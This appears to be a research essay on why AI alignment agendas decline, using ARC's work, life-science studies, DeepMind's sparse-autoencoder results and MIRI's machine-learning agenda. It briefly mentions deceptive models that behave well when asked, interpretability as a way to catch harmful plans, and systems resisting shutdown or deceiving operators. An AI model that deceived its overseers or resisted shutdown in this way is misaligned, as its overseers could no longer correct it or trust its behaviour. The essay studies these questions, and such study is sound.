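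ARC hoped to find a mathematical explanation for anything a neural network does, and to use such explanations to detect deception. Matolcsi's greatest worry was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and a deeper explanation would have to include American history. Researchers can accept that the two words go together as a brute fact, but then they need a principled reason not to accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" the same way, since a deceptive model could also behave well when asked.

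At the time, ARC hoped an automated search would use its limited computing power to explain the facts that mattered, but nobody knew how to specify which facts those were. Matolcsi feared the search might waste that power working out the theory of gravity from falling apples and the Moon's orbit, when the model itself had never connected the two. He gave the full plan roughly no chance of working and reported that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

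Most of these problems were too vague to work on, but Matolcsi admitted that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu thought about the agenda, so the problems might have been vague only to him. Christiano settled this in a 2026 reply, after returning to ARC, when he acknowledged that the organisation hadn't had a clear view of the matter in 2025. If ARC's work had collapsed that year, Matolcsi's posts would have been good evidence that Christiano's move to government wasn't the only cause.

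Christiano also described how the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes, and to accept brute facts only about the data the network receives. For example, ARC once expected to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Now it should be able to use its methods to estimate how much less likely a chess-playing network is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. This change means ARC no longer has to decide which parts of the computation deserve an explanation.

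This removes the problem Matolcsi described, but Christiano accepted that the new plan was more ambitious and moved the difficulty to earlier steps. The plan also replaces a vague problem with a clear one. If ARC can't explain networks that do purely computational tasks, it can't blame the messiness of real data, so Christiano expected it to succeed or fail faster. He has an interest in defending the agenda, but his answer is specific enough for others to test.

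Matolcsi also wrote that he would be extremely impressed, and would have more hope for the agenda, if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different simple tasks. ARC's 2026 result on networks with random weights doesn't meet that standard, because those networks haven't been trained.

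## Evidence from cases where only one of the two causes was present

Debate survived while iterated amplification faded, but the two agendas differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much their champions mattered. A natural experiment would give a cleaner comparison, because an event outside the researchers' control would change one possible cause of decline and leave the other alone. For example, illness or an accident might remove the champion of a healthy agenda, or an unexpected discovery might make an agenda less promising while its champion is still working on it.

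| | Promise holds | Promise is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Champion stays | Shows how often agendas decline anyway | Shows what lost promise does by itself |
| Champion departs | Shows what a departure does by itself | Could be the work of either cause |

People mostly argue about agendas that lost both their champion and their promise, but agendas that lost only one or neither are better evidence of which cause matters. If losing a champion alone rarely led to decline and losing promise alone usually did, lost promise would be the better explanation for the decline of an agenda that lost both. This reasoning can fail if the causes reinforce each other. A committed champion might sustain an agenda through several bad results, and a promising agenda might survive its champion's departure, but losing both could end it.

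Deaths provide the best examples of champions leaving for reasons unrelated to an agenda's promise. A heart attack doesn't depend on how the research is going, so studying deaths largely avoids the selection bias in a simple count of departures.

### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They drew the 452 from a list of 12,935 scientists with exceptional funding, citations, patents or honours. Their median age at death was 61, and they had published an average of 138 papers each.

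To see what happened to the stars' fields, the economists started with each paper on which a star was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, during the final five years of the star's life. They then used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other papers on closely related topics. The algorithm compared titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and did not use citations or coauthorship. Each starting paper and its related papers formed a small subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields for the stars who died. By the year of the star's death, the average subfield contained about 76 papers, about 68 of which had no identified author who had ever published with the star.

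#### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Comparing each subfield before and after the death would have given the wrong answer. Activity in these subfields peaked about two years before the star died and then fell, so someone who looked only at them could easily have blamed the death. But subfields whose stars were still alive rose and fell in much the same way. Azoulay and colleagues used these other subfields to work out how much of the fall would have happened anyway, with a method called difference-in-differences:

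1. They matched each dead star's paper with papers by living stars that had appeared in the same journal and year. The matched papers had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars' ages differed by no more than five years. A 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003, had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson.
2. They built a control subfield around each match with the same algorithm, which gave them 31,142 control subfields.
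3. They gave each control subfield the date of the death in its matched subfield, and measured how activity changed after that date in both groups.
4. They compared the two changes. Any extra change in the subfields that lost a star is the estimated effect of the death.

Suppose outsiders publish 200 papers a year in a group of subfields before the subfields' stars die and 190 afterwards, while the number in the control subfields falls from 200 to 175. Outsiders' output falls to 95% of its old level where the star died and to 87.5% in the control subfields. Since 0.95 / 0.875 = 1.086, outsiders' output, though it fell, is 8.6% higher than it would have been without the deaths.

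The real calculation also allowed for the age of each subfield, the calendar year and permanent differences between subfields. In simplified form, the model was:

expected papers = exp(β₁ × after + β₂ × after × star died + subfield effect + year effect + age effect)

Here "after" is 1 in the years following the real or assigned date of death and 0 before it, and "star died" is 1 only for subfields whose star died. β₁ measures the change both groups shared, and β₂ measures the extra change in subfields whose star died. The percentage effect of the death is exp(β₂) − 1.

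The method assumes that without the deaths, both groups would have changed by the same proportion. Nobody can observe this directly, but the two groups showed no clear difference in trend in the years before the deaths, which makes the assumption plausible.

#### Collaborators and outsiders

| Work by | Change in papers | Change in grants |
|---|---|---|
| The star's past collaborators | −20.7% | −23.3% |
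| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2% | +4.7% |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so a modest rise among everyone else outweighed the large fall among collaborators. The combined figures are imprecise; for papers, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 11%.

The outsiders were mostly new to the subfield rather than established rivals. Their work was also good, at least as measured by citations. The number of outsiders' papers in the most-cited 1% of biomedical research rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed. The new papers dealt with central topics in the subfield but tended to build on research from outside it. The problems the star had worked on therefore got plenty of attention, though the star's approach to them may have got less.

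About 41% of the stars died suddenly and 51% after a long illness. Sudden deaths are a better test, because scientists who know they are dying can choose successors, and their colleagues can change plans in advance. Azoulay and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately and found that outsiders' output rose slowly but steadily after both kinds of death. Outsiders' output varied more from year to year before expected deaths, but showed no clear trend. Each group gives a less precise estimate than the full sample, but there is no sign that preparation for expected deaths produced the main result.

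#### Does losing a champion kill a field?

In the life sciences, a field usually doesn't decline after losing its star scientist. The star's collaborators publish less, so someone who follows only their work will think the field is dying. But other people enter the field, and after about five years their extra papers make up for the ones the collaborators would have written.

The combined rise of 5.2% excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death. Azoulay and colleagues wanted to measure how everyone else responded, and including the star's papers would have produced an automatic fall. A funder deciding whether to replace a champion cares about total output, which could fall even if everyone else published slightly more.

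The study also suggests that some stars keep outsiders out of their fields while they are alive. When a star with more citations than the median star died, outsiders' output rose by about 13%. When a less-cited star died, it rose by only about 4%, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Deliberate obstruction can't explain much of this, because only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the main grant panels and only three had edited journals. Outsiders may instead have avoided competing with someone so eminent. Comparing more and less eminent stars gives weaker evidence than the main result, because the two groups work in different kinds of fields.

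Azoulay and colleagues concluded in their working paper that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they were more cautious in the published article. The newcomers didn't publish more overall, because they did less work in the subfields they came from. The largest gains came in subfields where the star's own programme had been losing momentum before the death. In these subfields the star's approach may have lost promise while the problems had not, and the death let other people try other approaches.

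A champion's death gives colleagues no reason to doubt the research, so the study measures the loss of the champion's work and leadership without the loss of confidence that an alignment champion's resignation can cause. But a champion who resigns can still answer questions and recommend a successor. We can't tell from the study which difference matters more.

### When findings fail

A journal's retraction of a paper seems to offer the opposite case, in which the work loses promise but its champions stay. A retraction publicly marks a finding as unreliable, and researchers who made an honest mistake usually keep their jobs.

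Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, included retractions in a study of 28,504 biomedical subfields built around the papers that Azoulay and his co-authors had used. They counted a subfield as collapsing when its citations fell over two years by an extreme amount for that subfield and didn't recover. By this definition, 4,480 collapsed. After a retraction notice appeared in a subfield, its odds of collapsing in a given year were about 6% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 28% lower to 57% higher, so retractions could have done no harm or a lot.

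This test might miss real damage. Most subfields contain dozens of papers, and the analysis treated the retraction of a minor paper the same as the retraction of the paper that started the subfield. It also adjusted for the subfield's recent citations and growth, so if a retraction reduced those before the subfield collapsed, the adjustment would have hidden part of the effect.

Fields that lose their central findings often lose their champion too. Around 2000, Piero Anversa and his collaborators claimed that stem cells could regenerate damaged heart muscle. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results, journals retracted more than 30 papers, and Anversa had to leave Harvard. Kang and colleagues describe a marked fall in citations to the subfield, which also hurt researchers who had studied heart regeneration with more rigorous methods. Because the field lost Anversa's findings and his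 leadership together, we can't tell from his case which loss caused the decline. But the harm to the more rigorous researchers shows that a scandal can make a field seem less promising than the evidence justifies.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In a clearer case from AI safety itself, a Google DeepMind team published negative results in 2025 about a method it had helped develop. The team cut back its own work on the method but stayed together.

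The method tries to make the inside of a neural network readable. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and a single number may help to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites such a list as a combination of a few patterns from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern will correspond to one concept that people can recognise. In a common version, training minimises:

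‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

Here x is the original list of numbers, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly the SAE uses pattern i. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance. If the patterns were reliable, overseers might use them to notice that a model was planning something harmful.

#### The negative results

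In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which don't use the SAE's dictionary and instead learn a weighted sum of the model's original activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

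Part of that parallel work was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which compared SAEs with simpler methods on many classification tasks. It reports that SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement over the simpler methods alone. SAEs had also looked useful for finding poor-quality data and misleading correlations, until simpler methods achieved similar results. Two of the DeepMind researchers co-wrote this paper, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

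These tests changed people's beliefs about SAEs without changing how well SAEs worked. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most earlier studies had judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, and few had rigorously compared them with standard methods. SAEs may therefore have been less promising all along than people thought.

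#### Why the team cut back

DeepMind's team had the people and skills to continue. Arb Research's 2025 review listed six of the eight people who reported the negative results as DeepMind safety researchers, along with other interpretability work that some of them published that year. The review named only a selection of researchers, so the absence of the other two doesn't show that they had left. Loss of confidence therefore explains the cut better than loss of staff does.

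This case shows that lost confidence can be enough to make a capable and well-funded team stop. It doesn't show what happens when an agenda loses promise but its champions carry on, because the researchers partly departed, in the sense used here, by reducing their work on SAEs while keeping their jobs.

#### What happened to the method

Other researchers were less discouraged. *Position* (2025), a defence of the method, points out that the negative results came from tasks where people already knew which concept they were looking for, such as whether a text mentions dogs. The natural approach to these tasks is to train a detector directly. SAEs had done better at discovering concepts that nobody had specified in advance. This distinction is sensible and relevant to safety, because overseers may not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but success at discovery is harder to measure. Even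 in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers thought it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of the idea.

People also argued about using SAEs to steer models, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, describes a paper that found simple methods better than SAEs at this, and a reply that claimed SAEs could win after all. (The dispute also inspired two verses of computer-generated rap.)

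Work on SAEs was still appearing in autumn 2026. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new way to check whether each pattern an SAE finds corresponds to a single concept, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines SAEs for models that process images. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tries to make a common type of SAE more reliable. It also cites a study from earlier that year on whether SAEs beat random baselines, so doubts about SAEs also remained.

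These papers don't show whether the total amount of work rose or fell, and some of that work may belong to a different agenda. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites recent papers that use sparse autoencoders to select training data and build search systems. Such uses could keep the term common in paper titles even if fewer people were using the method to try to make AI safer.

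A prominent DeepMind team's public loss of confidence in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't end research on them. Many groups already used SAEs, disagreed about what the negative results meant, and didn't need DeepMind's help to continue. If a single team had been doing nearly all the research, the same results and decision would probably have ended it.

### Why star-dominated fields are hard to interpret

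Losing a star scientist does little harm to the average biomedical subfield, but it may do more harm to fields that depend heavily on stars. Kang and colleagues found that these fields collapse more often, though the reasons could have little to do with the star's departure.

They mainly measured how far a subfield's findings had spread. They placed biomedical papers on a kind of map where papers from the same collaborative circles lie close together, and calculated the average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cited them. A subfield's social diffusion is low if most of its citations come from its authors' own circle, and high if it has convinced people who have no connection with them.

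Less diffused subfields, one standard deviation below average on this measure, had 74% higher odds of collapsing in a given year than subfields one standard deviation above average (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). Collapses were rare, with 4,480 in about 1.3 million subfield-years, or 0.34% a year. At that average rate, 74% higher odds would mean a yearly risk of about 0.45% for the less diffused subfields and 0.26% for the more diffused ones.

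The 74% also depends on how the researchers defined the subfields. When they used other definitions, the same comparison gave odds about 27% to 43% higher instead. The direction didn't change, so the relationship is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Subfields in which stars had written a larger share of the papers also collapsed more often. The fitted model predicts that about 13% of subfields would collapse at some point if stars had written none of the papers, and 22% if stars had written half. There are at least two explanations for this:

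- The field may depend on the star's work, students and reputation, and fall apart without them.
- The star's reputation may have made weak findings look promising, and the field collapses when people discover that they are weak.

The data on deaths favour the second explanation. After allowing for other changes around the same date, Kang and colleagues found that a star's death was associated with about 13% lower odds of collapse, with an interval from 26% lower to 3% higher. If dependence on the star were the main problem, deaths should have raised the odds. But this figure is an average over all the subfields in the sample, including many where the star had written only a few of the papers. A death might still be disastrous for a subfield where the star had written half the papers.

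A star's dominance can therefore be a confounder. It can make a field seem more promising than it is, which makes a later collapse more likely, and a star whose findings fail may leave at the same time.

Kang and colleagues interpret a star scientist's failure to influence distant researchers as a sign that others tried to extend the findings and failed. That may be true of a famous result in heart medicine. In a small field, it's just as likely that nobody outside the star's circle tried, in which case low diffusion is weak evidence about whether the findings are sound.

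### Scientists who stay while their methods lose promise

During the deep-learning revolution, many research agendas lost promise while their champions stayed. In late 2012, the image-recognition system AlexNet did so well that machine learning turned towards large neural networks within a few years. Most researchers hadn't expected this, and many of them had spent their careers on statistical methods that suddenly looked much less useful.

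Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 scientists who had published at one of two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012. They scored each scientist's persistence in a given year from 0 to 100, based on how closely the text of that year's papers resembled the scientist's earlier papers. They compared each scientist's more and less persistent years, allowing for past performance and collaborators.

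From 2013 on, a year with 10 points more persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers at these conferences, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. This gap was near zero until 2015 and then grew, so anyone relying on citations would have been slow to see that the older methods had lost their appeal.

#### Separating the topic from the scientist

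The citation penalty has two possible sources. Everyone may have lost interest in the topic, in which case persistence only looks harmful, or the scientist may be cited less than others working on the same topic.

Bao and colleagues tested in two ways whether a topic's popularity explained the penalty for persistence. They first measured whether each scientist's topics were growing or shrinking and added this to the model. Growing topics attracted more citations, but the penalty barely changed, from 0.154 to 0.152 percentile points for each point of persistence. They then ranked papers only against others on the same topic from the same year, and the penalty fell to 0.124. The topic's popularity therefore explained about a fifth of the penalty, and the rest came from differences between scientists working on the same topic.

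This doesn't prove that persistence made anyone's work worse. Scientists choose how persistent to be, and those who changed direction may have had skills that suited deep learning. The researchers also matched 926 pairs of scientists who had been similar before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The persistent scientists published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one percentile point lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Citations are an imperfect measure of promise, especially when a whole field is following a fashion.

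#### What this means for champions who stay

Even with these caveats, the study suggests that a champion's continued work is not proof of promise. Scientists who had published a lot tended to change direction less, as did those in large or long-established teams. They may have been right to stay, since persistence kept their output high. But someone who judged the old methods by how much their best-known advocates published would have been slow to notice that the field's interest had moved elsewhere.

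The same could happen to an alignment agenda. A champion can keep it going for years after most other researchers have stopped expecting much from it. When the champion leaves, output falls at once. The departure would be the immediate cause, which makes it easy to miss that the agenda's prospects might have been poor for a decade.

Bao and colleagues also suggest that newcomers may not need to wait for established figures to die or retire, because new technology can create room for them by making old expertise less valuable.

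### Why small agendas may behave differently

Many alignment agendas have between one and five researchers, so it is risky to assume that they would recover as biomedical subfields do. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a very different structure, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are tiny.

The main problem with applying the life-science results to alignment is that a champion may write a much larger share of an agenda's papers. According to Kang and colleagues, stars had written an average of about 15% of the papers in a subfield. If that share disappears, collaborators publish 20.7% less and outsiders publish 8.6% more, the subfield still produces about 90% as many papers as it would have with the star. In an invented alignment agenda where the champion writes 60% of the papers, collaborators write 30% and outsiders write 10%, the same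 percentage changes would leave about 35% of the output. The champion's departure would look devastating, even though everyone else had responded as they did in the life sciences.

In practice, the outsiders might not respond at all. In the study of deaths, newcomers came from neighbouring subfields, and the pool was large, since American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. Only a few people may be able to follow a small alignment agenda, and most of them probably have their own. Azoulay and colleagues also found signs that outsiders were less likely to enter fields where people shared the same methods and often worked together. The differences were too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that outsiders may be less likely to take up agendas built around one person's ideas.

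Azoulay and colleagues suggest that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. An outsider can work on a mathematical problem without a laboratory, and there may be no established group to get in the way.

In biomedicine, outsiders took about five years to make up for the drop in the collaborators' papers. Someone who expects very powerful AI within five years would count a delay that long as a failure to recover.

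Researchers also can't easily run the same kind of study on alignment. For an agenda that normally produces three papers a year, an 8.6% increase would mean about one extra paper every four years, which is far too small a change to notice. Pooling many agendas would help if there were enough of them. Suppose 30% of agendas decline when their champions stay and 50% decline when champions leave for unrelated reasons. A study would need about 93 agendas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reviewers counted only about 70 alignment agendas in 2025, and few of those have lost a champion for reasons clearly unrelated to the research.

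The fall in collaborators' output is the result most likely to carry over to alignment research, because small agendas consist mostly of the champion and a few collaborators. Funders can address it by supporting those collaborators through the first years without the champion. ARC's continuation without its founder in charge suggests that this can work in favourable circumstances.

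## Weighing the evidence in one case: MIRI's machine-learning agenda

There are too few alignment agendas to establish statistically what usually happens when a champion leaves, so explaining why one declined requires evidence about that particular agenda. Political scientists have the same problem when they study a single revolution or tax reform. Many use process tracing, in which they list the rival explanations, work out what evidence would probably exist if each were true, and look for it.

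### How process tracing works

Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (Spring 2014), sorts evidence by what it could prove. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to remain possible. For example, the police can rule out a murder suspect who was abroad on the night of the crime. A suspect who was in town passes the test, but so do thousands of other people.

A smoking-gun test works the other way round. Finding the suspect with a gun that has just been fired almost proves the case, but failing to find one means little, because most murderers get rid of the gun. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and excludes the rest. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, says it is rarely available in practice. Anything weaker is called a straw in the wind, which makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely but neither confirms nor excludes it.

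Bayes' rule puts numbers on these differences. For two rival explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E:

**odds of A against B after seeing E = odds before × P(E | A) / P(E | B)**

P(E | A) is the probability of finding the evidence if A is true, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose we start at even odds and find evidence that is three times as probable under A as under B. The odds become 3 to 1 for A, so A has a probability of 75%, as long as one of the two explanations is right. The table gives invented numbers for each kind of test.

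| Test of explanation A | Chance of passing if A is true | Chance of passing if B is true | A passes: multiply odds by | A fails: multiply odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 1/8 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 1/1.2 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 1/20 |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1/1.5 |

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, give step-by-step guidelines for this kind of reasoning. They demonstrate the guidelines on Fairfield's earlier study of taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, replacing its process-tracing tests with an explicit Bayesian analysis.

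Numbers can make a hunch look more scientific than it is. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports Macartan Humphreys's good reply that researchers have to make these judgements anyway, and that the Bayesian method makes them visible. Other people can then see which number they disagree with.

When there are several pieces of evidence, we can multiply their ratios only if we allow for what we already know. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, derive Bayes' rule from the product rule of probability, which also covers this situation:

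P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A and E₁)

The last term is the probability of the second piece of evidence given the first. If one researcher tends to copy another's doubts, this probability is high under both explanations, so the second opinion does little to distinguish them.

### The agenda and its eight problems

MIRI's machine-learning agenda is a good case for this method because MIRI published forecasts that covered it and later scored them, and the agenda's leader publicly explained why she stopped working on it. In May 2016, MIRI announced that half of its research team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year (MIRI 2016). The agenda was based on the assumption that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning, which MIRI's older agenda, on agent foundations, had left open.

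Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS). Some of the examples below come from MIRI's announcement.

| Problem | What a solution would do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier asks for help when its training examples leave the answer open |
| Robust human imitation | A system answers questions as well as a trusted person would, and doesn't just produce sentences that look human |
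| Informed oversight | A system that writes stories also reports what it copied, because its supervisor might not spot plagiarism |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A robot puts a real sandwich in the room and doesn't settle for fooling the camera |
| Conservative concepts | A system that has learned from 100 burritos makes ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that are cheaper |
| Impact measures | A house-building AI doesn't demolish the neighbours' houses for materials |
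| Mild optimization | A system stops once it has achieved its goal well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system has no reason to deceive its operators or resist being switched off |

Taylor's most concrete ideas were about inductive ambiguity identification. The paper introduces it with a parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but only by recognising the weather, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better system would detect that its training data included no American tanks in sunshine, and would ask how to label one.

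One existing approach was KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". In a simple version, it works like this:

1. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, such as "Soviet tanks have this shape" and "Soviet tanks appear in bright pictures".
2. For each new picture, it works out the answer under every hypothesis still on the list. If the answers agree, it gives that answer.
3. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", and a person supplies the correct label.
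4. It deletes every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer.

If one of N hypotheses is always right, the learner never makes a mistake and asks at most N − 1 questions, because each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. Suppose the learner describes each picture with 30 yes-or-no features, and each hypothesis is that a particular feature identifies a Soviet tank. It will ask at most 29 questions. But if it considers every possible rule for combining the features, some rules will always disagree about a combination it hasn't seen, so it has to ask about each of roughly a billion combinations.

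Taylor and colleagues described a similar difficulty. They wanted methods that would work for sets of hypotheses as rich as neural networks, but efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets. The guarantee also depends on one of the hypotheses being right. A variant relaxed this requirement, but the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of features. Methods that are right about 95% of the time were not enough, because the aim was a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes.

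### What the documents show

MIRI (2016) expected "modest" progress that year in value specification (giving an AI the right goal) and error tolerance (keeping it safe when the goal is slightly wrong), the two areas that covered most of the AAMLS work. On 21 March 2017, Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, forecast only "limited" progress in both for the rest of the year. MIRI published his forecasts in *2017 Updates and Strategy* and the scores in *2018 research plans and predictions*. The table lists each forecast before its score, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

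| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter agents) | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |

The low scores are weaker evidence against AAMLS than they look. The 2015 scores predate the agenda, and the 2016 scores cover only its first months. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) attributed that year's shortfall partly to how preliminary the work was and partly to the time the team had spent writing up results and proposals, which left less time for research. MIRI thought it was still unclear how tractable the problems were.

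The 2017 results can also make AAMLS look more successful than it was. MIRI later merged most of its work on error tolerance, value specification and Vingean reflection into one category, "robust delegation", and its 2017 review reported a forecast of 1 and a score of 4 for that category. The separate scores show that the 4 came from Vingean reflection. Error tolerance beat its forecast by only one point, and some of that progress may have been unrelated to AAMLS.

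Taylor gave her own account in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. It is undated, but it covers her work up to April 2017, and another post linked to it that October. She thought progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, though she had no strong intuition that anyone could make progress on them. Her work on ambiguity, with help from a junior colleague, Ryan Carey, now looked to her like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident.

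Taylor also admitted that she strongly preferred theory, which suited these problems badly. A mathematician working on logical uncertainty could recognise a good solution, but she wasn't sure that the problem of environmental goals could be stated mathematically.

Taylor's most important remark for dating her departure is that "though I was officially lead on AAMLS, I mostly did other things". Around September 2016 she was working on logical induction, MIRI's major result on logical uncertainty. She spent the end of the year thinking about why Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed, then moved on to a problem about induction, and then to social epistemology and strategy. (She dates the last two to early 2016, evidently meaning 2017, since she only conceived the agenda around March 2016.) She expected this work to have been more valuable than working on AAMLS, but recommended the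 paper, especially to people new to AI safety.

In its 2017 review, published late in 2018, MIRI called the work less obviously tractable than its other agendas, but it also described the problems as "highly important" and said it revisited them regularly. In April 2017 it had expected to spend about $2.25 million, but it spent just under $2.1 million. The largest deviation from its planned spending came from the researchers' move to other projects, on good terms. Moving people between projects inside MIRI wouldn't have saved money, so at least some of them presumably left. MIRI (2017) had already mentioned high turnover among its research staff that year.

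### What the tests rule out

The explanation that the agenda declined for lack of money fails a hoop test. MIRI raised about $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, so it could easily have paid people to continue the work.

Shorter timelines don't explain the decline well either. By early 2017, MIRI's senior staff had concluded that very powerful AI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. But MIRI's *New paper*, the post that launched AAMLS, presented AAMLS as the agenda for a future in which advanced AI comes relatively soon and grows out of existing machine learning. Shorter timelines should therefore have made AAMLS more attractive than agent foundations, which MIRI kept.

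Lost promise and the champion's departure both pass their hoop tests. MIRI's expectations had fallen by the time it cut the work back, as they should have if lost promise was the cause. Taylor was the agenda's official leader and had written most of the paper, so she was central enough for her departure to have been the cause.

Neither explanation has decisive evidence in its favor. For lost promise, such evidence might be a memo from the summer of 2016 in which MIRI decided to wind the agenda down because the problems were intractable. For departure, it might be a record of MIRI searching for a new leader and failing to find one. The remaining evidence is weak, and the only way to use it is to estimate how much weight each piece deserves.

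### An illustrative calculation

The two explanations need definitions that don't overlap. "Lost promise" means MIRI would have kept the agenda going if the problems had seemed more promising. "Departure" means Taylor stopped for reasons unrelated to the agenda's prospects, and the work declined as a result. If Taylor lost faith in the agenda and nobody could continue it without her, the decline counts as lost promise. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether persuading her to stay would have saved the agenda. It also leaves out the possibility that either cause would have been enough alone.

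All the probabilities in this table are invented, to show how the method works.

| Evidence | Probability if promise was lost | Probability if departure was the cause | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI forecast little progress in both areas | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Taylor mainly blamed the problems' difficulty | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Her colleagues on the agenda moved on too | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
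| MIRI's budget had assumed that they would stay | 40% | 60% | 1/1.5 |
| Nobody visibly took over the whole programme | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

The budget is slight evidence for departure, because an organisation that has given up on an agenda is less likely to plan to pay the people who work on it. The lack of a successor is hardly evidence either way, since agendas often go without one for reasons unrelated to their promise.

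Starting from even odds:

1 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 × (1/1.5) × 1.2 = 7.2

The odds are 7.2 to 1 in favour of lost promise, which is a probability of 7.2 / 8.2, or 88%.

This is too confident, because the forecasts and Taylor's reasons probably aren't independent. Soares would naturally have asked Taylor, who led the agenda, how it was going before he predicted its progress. If she told him that the problems were very hard, his forecast was partly her opinion, and her later statement repeats it. Given the low forecast, we should expect Taylor to blame the difficulty of the problems under either explanation. If the probabilities that she would do so are now 90% and 75%, the ratio for her reasons falls from 2 to 1.2. The total becomes 4.3 to 1, or 81%.

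The table omits MIRI's 2018 remark about tractability for the same reason. MIRI made it well after Taylor had explained herself, so including it would probably count her opinion a third time.

### The best case for departure

Someone who thinks departure was the cause could argue that AAMLS never got a proper trial. MIRI meant to spend half of its research effort on the agenda for at least a year, but within months the agenda's leader was mostly doing other things, and the team was short of research time anyway. Even a promising agenda would have produced little under those conditions.

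This argument weakens the forecasts most. MIRI explained that the forecasts combined how easy Soares thought progress would be with how many hours researchers would spend. By March 2017, Taylor had been busy with other work for about six months, and MIRI's strategy post described her current project as a problem about induction. Soares therefore had good reason to forecast limited progress on AAMLS even if he thought its problems were tractable.

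Soares's other forecasts support this. His forecast for logical uncertainty fell from 5 to 2, a bigger drop than in either of the AAMLS areas, although MIRI had just had a great success there. He gave Vingean reflection a 1 two years in a row, and it scored 4 both times. A low forecast from Soares was not a reliable sign that a problem was hopeless, so a ratio of 1.5 seems fairer than 3.

The order of events also fits departure. Taylor was already working on logical induction about a month after MIRI publicly forecast modest progress on AAMLS. No public document from that autumn shows that anyone had lost confidence in the agenda. Logical induction was the most important result MIRI had produced, and it would have been natural for her to help with it however AAMLS was going. But Taylor suspected that she kept finding other work more appealing because the AAMLS problems were so hard, and she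 was in the best position to notice.

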